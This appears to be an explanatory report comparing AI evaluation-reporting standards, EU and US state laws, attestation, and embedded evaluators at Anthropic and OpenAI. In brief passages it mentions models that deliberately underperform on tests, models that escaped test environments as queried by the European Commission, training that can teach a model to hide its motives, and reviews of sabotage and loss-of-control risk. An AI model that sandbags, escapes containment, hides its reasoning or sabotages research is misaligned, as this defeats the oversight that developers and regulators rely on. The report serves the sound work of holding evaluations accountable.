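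A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks can be solved. According to Mowshowitz, a model solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, but not all of the tasks are solvable. If 100 were impossible, the model would have solved 44% of the rest, and if 400 were, it would have solved 73%.

Reports are still weakest on thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical. It is met if a model doubles the pace of the company's progress, and Anthropic concluded that its model did not. METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and Mowshowitz argues that a company can't confidently rule out a factor of 2 on that evidence. His argument isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate refers to a newer internal model, but he could make it only because the threshold had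 a number and the estimate had an interval. On biology and hacking, he could only ask what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the reports of spring 2025.

What happened next supports STREAM's rule that everything should be in one document. Mowshowitz reports that, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the AI research threshold, so someone who read only the system card would have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

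### Would another scorer agree?

All of these findings depend on someone's judgment about whether a report contained a detail. McCaslin and colleagues took this problem seriously enough to try STREAM with five scorers, but they give no figure for how often the five agreed, so the trial does not show that they solved it.

Reed and colleagues also don't report how closely their scorers agreed. They found that applying the criteria "unavoidably required some subjective judgement" and expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their scores.

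Even the STREAM team seems to have read one passage of OpenAI's o3 report in two ways. McCaslin and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not clearly explaining how it had changed ProtocolQA. Two months later, Reed and colleagues praised the same report for explaining the change very clearly. A scorer has to give the explanation a single mark, but the two papers may have been judging different details, since OpenAI could have clearly said that it removed the answer options without saying how it reworded the questions.

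Changing one mark in each report can reverse the ranking of two developers. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA (55%), and the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 for its best test (48%). If another scorer counted one fewer criterion for o3 and one more for Claude 4, Claude 4 would lead by 52% to 50%. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19 (26%), so it would still rank well below the other two after a change of that size.

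Reuel and colleagues do report high agreement, with a kappa between 0.865 and 0.895 for most of the labels. But these figures measure how consistently two people sorted recommendations from research papers into categories, not whether two people would give the same score to a model report.

A small study could test whether different people score reports the same way using STREAM. Five people who hadn't worked on STREAM could independently score the same ten reports and publish a kappa for each criterion. Criteria with low agreement would need rewording or might have to be removed.

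### Does a higher score mean a better test?

Nobody has shown that it does. STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards all score what a report discloses, not how good the test was.

Fuller reporting may go along with better evaluations. A developer that never compared its auto-grader with experts may decide to do so once it has to disclose the omission, and a team that keeps good records probably makes fewer mistakes. But a well-described test can still be a poor one. In the o3 report, OpenAI accurately described the answer format of its virology test, yet the test failed to detect that the new model was better.

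A count of criteria also treats every detail as equally important, so readers learn more from seeing which criteria a report meets than from its total. Under STREAM, a developer can earn a point for saying how many days it gave its safety team to think, and another for describing its elicitation in full. A report that earns only the first point gets the same total as one that earns only the second, but it is far less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

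To test the connection properly, researchers could ask biologists and measurement experts to rate the evaluations without seeing the reporting scores, then compare their ratings with those scores. The experts would need details that the worst reports leave out, so the developers would have to supply them.

### Do reporting standards work?

The studies above each examined what people had published at one point in time, and Reed and colleagues scored reports written before STREAM existed. None was a controlled test of a reporting standard for AI evaluations, so the studies can show that details are missing, but not that a checklist would lead anyone to add them.

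The case for standards therefore relies on evidence from other fields. McCaslin and colleagues write that established fields have benefited from standards, and cite the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. The evidence from medicine is encouraging but modest. A 2012 Cochrane review found that trial reports were more complete on most items in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not, but many trial reports still lacked essential details. The journals also chose whether to endorse the guidelines, so those that did may already have had stricter editors.

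Much of this may not apply to AI developers, who can publish without an editor's approval. If CONSORT left large gaps even with editors' support, a voluntary checklist for companies in a hurry might well achieve less. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas thousands of research groups run clinical trials, so a standard could change most of the important reports if three or four safety teams adopted it.

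Academic papers on AI are closer to the medical case. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test an existing language model on an applied task. They say the medical guidelines don't cover such papers, and they want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist and funders to make it a condition of grants. If only some journals adopted it, researchers could compare them with the journals that didn't, as they did with CONSORT.

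For model reports, a randomised trial of STREAM's template would be more convincing than scoring the next reports from the same three companies to see whether they improved. Those scores would be hard to interpret, because McCaslin and colleagues consulted people at leading AI companies while drafting STREAM, and the reports may have been getting longer anyway. Outside evaluators write many reports a year, so a trial could give the template to a randomly chosen half of these evaluators before they start. Scorers who don't know which evaluators received it would then count the missing details.

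## Has anyone adopted or required such reporting?

Some outside evaluators voluntarily follow a reporting standard, and the European Union has an official code that covers much of what a full record should contain. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require summaries. None of these measures seems to give the public a right to a full record of the prompts, elicitation, test conditions and grading.

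"Adopted" can mean several things, so it helps to separate four levels of commitment:

- Recommendation: a body publishes a list of details and hopes that testers will report them.
- Declaration: an organisation states publicly that it follows such a list.
- Agreement: a contract, a membership or a signed code obliges an organisation to follow it.
- Law: a legislature requires the details, and an authority can punish anyone who leaves them out.

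Suppose the developer of the laboratory test publishes only the line "laboratory questions, 60%, below the threshold of concern". If the developer ignored a recommendation, critics can complain. If it had declared that it follows a standard, they can also show that it broke its word. A contract partner could refuse to work with the developer again, and a regulator could demand the missing record and perhaps impose a fine.

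### Recommendations and declarations

ISED's guidance is voluntary. For example, it recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but no evaluator has to provide them. The advice from OpenAI and Anthropic isn't binding either, and publishing it doesn't commit either company to follow it in its own model reports. UK AISI's elicitation checklist is a little closer to adoption because the institute made it for its own teams, but it mainly covers how staff run and record experiments, not what the institute publishes.

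People at leading AI companies commented on a draft of STREAM, and some earlier model reports happened to meet some of its criteria, but neither fact shows that a company has adopted it. A developer could adopt STREAM by naming the version it follows and stating, for each test, which criteria its report meets.

AEF-1 has clearer support. SecureBio says it has adopted the standard and follows it in every model assessment. NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio also promises to publish corrections to its reports and keep a dated changelog of its practices, so outsiders can see if it relaxes one of its rules.

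SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and that it reduced the scope of its assessment but received only four days. AEF-1 notes that independent evaluators often need at least 20. The disclosure lets readers give a reassuring result less weight, but the standard did not get SecureBio any more time.

NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. METR acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also discloses that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people who worked on the evaluation have close personal relationships with company employees. Both organisations now disclose more about payment and conflicts of interest than any of the outside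 evaluators' documents that Staufer and colleagues scored, though two examples can't show that the whole field has improved.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord concerns testing more than reporting, and NPR mentions no list of details that the companies must publish about a test. A company could apparently keep its pledge by hiring an evaluator without publishing anything about how the evaluator worked.

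### Contracts and bargaining power

An evaluator's contracts could require developers to report details such as how much time and access the evaluator had. SecureBio's contracts already forbid developers to train on its tests, which helps prevent contamination but doesn't govern what developers report. An industry body could also make reporting a condition of membership. SecureBio co-developed the AEF-1 standard as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum and says it has adopted it, but doesn't describe it as a condition of membership.

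Evaluators have little power to demand more disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. If an evaluator insists on full disclosure, a company may give access to a competitor with lower standards instead, unless all the competitors insist on the same terms.

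### What the EU's code requires

The strongest existing agreement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. For developers that sign the code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it.

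One chapter covers safety and security and applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to write a Model Report before they place such a model on the EU market. The report must include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with:

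- how the developer conducted the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they involved;
- how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- what access and resources the internal and outside testers had.

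The random samples are an improvement on STREAM's single example, because the developer cannot pick a question that makes the test look good. But five are too few to measure the quality of a test. If one in ten of the laboratory questions were faulty, the chance that five random samples would include at least one faulty question is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

More often than not, the samples would reveal nothing wrong. Raising the chance of finding a problem to 95% would take 29 samples. However, the code requires signatories to supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the regulator asks.

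The code's strictest requirements concern elicitation. Elicitation techniques must be at least state of the art and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds the developers expect ordinary users to have. Even an accurate report would therefore probably fall short if it listed only a plain prompt and a temperature.

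The rules on test conditions require the developer to describe the versions it will release and how their safeguards differ. The developer must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited. Its test teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These rules would help a regulator notice when a 60% score counts 20 refusals as wrong answers.

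The code covers prompts and graders in much less detail. The developer must describe the tasks, but no provision on the Model Report specifically requires it to name who wrote them or explain how it chose them. It must also describe the scoring, but a sentence such as "a language model marked the answers with a rubric" might be enough. The code's glossary mentions blind grading, agreement between human annotators and keeping test data out of training, but only as examples of how a developer may show that an evaluation is sound.

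The code also requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to STREAM's question about what evidence would have changed the developer's mind. The developer must update its Model Report if one of those conditions occurs, or if an incident or a better evaluation method undermines its reasoning. Each update needs a dated changelog.

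### Who sees the Model Report

The developer must give the full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model is placed on the market. The report must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim version with its justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. This version doesn't have to describe how the tests were run, so the regulator could have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks after a release.

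The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from it. For the laboratory test, the AI Office would receive the score, an account of the questions, grading and elicitation, the microbiologists' score, and at least five randomly chosen answers. The public might learn only that the developer tested for biological risk and found it acceptable.

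A developer could therefore comply fully with the code and still fail most of STREAM's criteria, which cover only the public report. But the code does require signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and to provide them to the AI Office on request.

A developer that shows a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs neither an outside evaluation nor a public summary for it. The new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The earlier model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. This requirement limits the build-up of small gains that McCaslin and colleagues warn about.

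### Does the EU require outside testing?

Public statements conflict on whether the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, calls such testing an obligation. NPR reported that the Act only recommends it.

The code's text explains part of the disagreement. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test their models, except when a model is similarly safe or safer, or when the developer searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but can try to prove compliance in another way.

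The code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, the same figure as in AEF-1. OpenAI has signed the code, but SecureBio had four days with Astra. That is not necessarily a breach, since the 20 days are an example and other testers may have had longer. But the Model Report has to describe the time and access that outside evaluators received, or the evaluators have to tell the AI Office directly, so the regulator should be able to ask why SecureBio had so little time.

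### Who has signed

In August 2025, Kroet (2025) of Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of 1 August 2026 has 21 companies that signed all the chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Most of the best-known Western developers have thus accepted the rules on Model Reports, but outsiders can't easily check how well the reports comply because they don't receive the full versions.

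### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million at the 3% rate, so it would have a strong financial reason to answer the regulator's questions.

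The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Other questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

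According to Mondaq, the Commission can demand any information it needs to check compliance, and a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The AI Office could therefore ask for the grader's error rates or the origin of the test prompts, even though the code does not require every Model Report to include them.

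On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

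If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the code requires the developer to send an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. The report covers the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. The developer later adds an analysis of the causes, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. These reports record test conditions fairly well, but developers write them only after something has gone wrong and they have noticed it, and Anthropic took months to discover some of its incidents.

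By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. The published accounts of the requests mention outside testing, monitoring and incidents, but not rubrics, graders or the sources of prompts. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build its capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Even a complete Model Report is the developer's own account, so somebody has to check it against the underlying records.

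### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

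The law does not require these summaries to state who wrote the test prompts, how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, which safeguards were active or who graded the answers. The line about laboratory questions, with a sentence on outside evaluators, might well be enough to comply. This was deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the law a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

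Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They can submit these summaries confidentially. According to a digest from Plural Policy, the law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so an outsider who wanted to know how a company had tested a model before using it in its own research could not get the summary that way.

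The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group does credit the law with holding developers legally accountable to their own commitments.

That accountability could make a voluntary reporting standard enforceable without any change in the law. If a developer committed in its framework to reporting every biological test according to STREAM, California could presumably hold it to that commitment. But the same rule gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since the state could enforce only the commitments the company had made.

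*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how detailed these frameworks should be as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. It says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Carnegie is more positive about SB 53 than Americans for Responsible Innovation, but both think verification needs more work.

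Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these moves next to their names, and readers should have the same kind of information about a model's evaluators.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act, because all three generally require developers to disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks. Developers must therefore describe their approach, but they can do so without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat a test.

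### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois went further in 2026 by enacting SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a framework that covers risk assessment and outside evaluation, among other topics, and update it every year. They must also publish transparency reports before deploying new or substantially modified models.

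The report has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, these summaries must be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that neither California nor New York has this requirement. Machine-readable summaries could help projects such as Evaluation Cards, but a program can only extract details that the developer included.

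Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring an audit. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Carahsoft puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

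An audit of this kind checks whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, and does not necessarily test the model again. Its value for reporting depends largely on how specific the framework is. If the company promises only to "evaluate biological risks before release", it could pass once the auditor confirms that it ran the laboratory test, even if it never compared its auto-grader with an expert. If it also promises to publish both of the grader's error rates, the auditor could check whether it did.

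SB 315 also encourages, but does not require, disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", in a provision quoted by Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If developers came to regard STREAM or a similar standard as best practice, Illinois would be encouraging them to follow it, but couldn't fine them under that provision for leaving out a rubric.

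### Federal law

A federal law could change what the states require. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply with certain federal standards instead, but according to Wilson Sonsini, such a standard would have to match the Illinois requirements for catastrophic-risk assessment and independent audits. A federal standard without audits would therefore not qualify. The California and New York provisions are narrower and cover only incident reporting. Congress could also try to override state law directly.

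According to NPR, the White House accord signalled no federal regulation for now. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU hopes this will help its push for a global agreement. Uuk reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress but expects it to take time. If Congress takes up reporting requirements, California's SB 53 is an obvious starting point. Carnegie presents the state's experience as evidence for federal policymakers, but Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against simply copying the law.

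The table compares the instruments on the four matters a full record should cover. The entries for the accord, New York and Illinois are based on descriptions by NPR and law firms, which may leave out details in the original texts.

| Instrument | Level | Prompts | Elicitation | Test conditions | Grading | Who gets the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Declaration | Names of the tests, and which are private | Scaffolds, tools and settings | Model configurations, access and time | Little detail | The public, with redactions |
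| White House accord | Declaration | None described | None described | None described | None described | No publication duty described |
| EU code of practice | Agreement, backed by law | Tasks and at least five random samples; not authorship | Yes, to a state-of-the-art level | Versions, safeguards, settings and testers' access | Method of scoring; agreement only as an example | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
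| California SB 53 | Law | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | The public; the state gets summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | None described | None described | None described | None described | The public, through general disclosures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | None described | None described | None described | None described | The public, in summary; auditors check compliance |

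## What should not be published, and who can check it?

Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives a developer's full Model Report and the public gets at most a summary. Some secrecy is reasonable. Details of a safety test can help attackers, spoil the test for later use or reveal commercial secrets, and writing them up takes staff time just before a release. But each of these reasons applies to only some of the fields in a full record:

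| Reason | Fields it affects | Fields it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | Dangerous questions and answers, rubrics that list the correct steps, detailed threat models, prompts that defeat safeguards | Number and authorship of questions, model version, refusals, grader's error rates, human baseline, uncertainty |
| Spoiled tests | Questions, answer keys and rubrics that the developer wants to use again | Everything else |
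| Commercial secrets | Training data, fine-tuning methods, unusual scaffolds, facts about unreleased models | Authorship of questions, grading, baselines, active safeguards, thresholds |
| Staff time | Fields that need new work, such as a human baseline or a check of the auto-grader | Facts already in the test's files, such as version, settings, attempts and dates |

McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of details that could help attackers: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A laboratory question or its rubric might contain such details, but the grader's error rates don't.

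The need to protect tests is just as narrow. The developer of the laboratory test has 70 unpublished questions, so it could publish one as an example, retire it, and still have 69 to use.

Commercial secrecy mostly concerns how a company made its model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic removed from the public version: details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research is going. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from these details. Elicitation is harder to handle because commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse both apply to it.

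The argument that reporting takes too much staff time is hard to assess. STREAM's sample answers are often short, but a real safety team would have to collect the facts before writing its own. A developer that runs out of time could add the missing details later in a dated update, but that would be too late for anyone who wanted to object to the release.

### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological tests by how widely developers should share them. The brief reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies and is deliberately cautious. It recommends that developers share a detail more widely only if they are highly confident that it won't help attackers or draw attention to a form of misuse.

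| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, background of human participants, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | For example, government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, model enhancements such as scaffolds and fine-tuning\* |
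| 3. Private | Those who need it to make the model safe, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier depending on the results.

Much of the public tier matches STREAM. Under both, the developer should publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed, and describe the human participants and their scores.

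STREAM and the Forum's brief disagree most about detailed methods. STREAM's minimum requires a public account of the prompting, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning, whereas the Forum reserves details of scaffolds and fine-tuning for trusted networks. According to a footnote in the brief, many experts argued for publishing these details, but there was not enough consensus. The brief suggests that developers could publish general points, such as the hours they spent or whether the model had tools. For the laboratory test, the public might learn that the testers spent 150 hours and gave the model web search, but not the contents of the system prompt or how the scaffold handled memory.

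The Forum and STREAM also disagree about how much of the interpretation to publish. The Forum wants developers to publish scores and general risk levels, but to share most of the detailed reasoning connecting the two only within trusted networks. STREAM requires developers to publish this reasoning, including what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Forum's caution seems excessive, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a score of 65% would have led to more safeguards.

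If a test reveals a serious vulnerability, the Forum advises developers not to publish which model has it. This protects people in that case, but when tiers depend on the results, readers can't tell whether a missing detail is routine or a sign of trouble.

Some experts cited in the brief want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. This looks like a good compromise, because such a claim depends heavily on elicitation and attackers learn little from a method that failed to elicit the ability. The same method might, however, work on the next, stronger model.

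Under STREAM's attestation process, a developer may omit a detail and still earn the credit if it reasonably believes that publishing the detail would not be in the public interest. It must also confirm in the model report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. The Forum's brief has no such step, so a developer could share its methods with a supplier or a competitor without the public knowing. A developer could still follow both documents by keeping its scaffold within a trusted network and publishing an attestation from a member that is truly independent.

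### What makes an attestation useful

A sentence such as "outside experts reviewed our methods" tells readers almost nothing. Suppose that the developer of the laboratory test withheld its system prompt and all but one of its new questions. A useful attestation might read:

> We read all 100 questions, the rubric, the system prompt and the records of all 500 attempts, and the report describes them accurately. We regraded 50 answers and found error rates close to the published ones. We could not search the training data for the questions. The developer did not pay us. It removed two sentences about its scaffold from this statement, and neither affects our conclusions.

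For its 2025 review, METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It assessed what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the text, so readers knew that nothing else had been removed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted information that was important for the conclusions.

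METR rated the adequacy of the information behind 15 claims separately from the quality of the analysis, and found the information sufficient for 12. The other three each had a significant gap that did not threaten the main conclusion. For example, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to sabotage safety research. Readers who can't see the evidence can use these ratings to tell a lack of information from a weak argument. The distinction also mattered in METR's (2026) review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it again read an unredacted version.

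The attesting party also needs to be able to ask questions. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even so, METR could interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the newer model.

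How much the attesting party must see depends on the claim. The test files may be enough to check a benchmark score. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model are insufficient for judging loss-of-control risk, because serious problems can arise while a company is using a model internally and because much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. To vouch for a developer's account of that risk, the attesting party therefore needs earlier versions of the model and records of its internal use.

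Outside reviewers need enough time to examine the material they are given access to. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

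### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but is employed by someone else. Anthropic announced the first arrangement with employee-like access on 15 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

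OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies, based on his account and NDTV's.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings without approval, apart from narrow redactions |
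| SecureBio at Anthropic | Enough to review the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | Its assessment, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

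SecureBio's terms for reviewing the chapter are hard to reconcile with its commitment that developers cannot remove unfavourable findings, although that commitment concerns its assessments of models. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

OpenAI's terms give evaluators considerably less than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose any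 refusal to confirm. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. This right is probably the most important one for readers, because it lets them discount a reassuring result from an evaluator who saw very little.

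Independence is hard to secure while developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which may well help safety, but an attestation from Goodfire would carry less weight than one from METR, which takes no payment for this work.

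### What METR could tell the public

METR had already begun a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the result shows what attestation can achieve and where it fails. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

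According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not have discovered the difference between the public and non-public versions from the public one alone, however detailed its account of the tests.

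However, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the October terms give it. METR was allowed to say when its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

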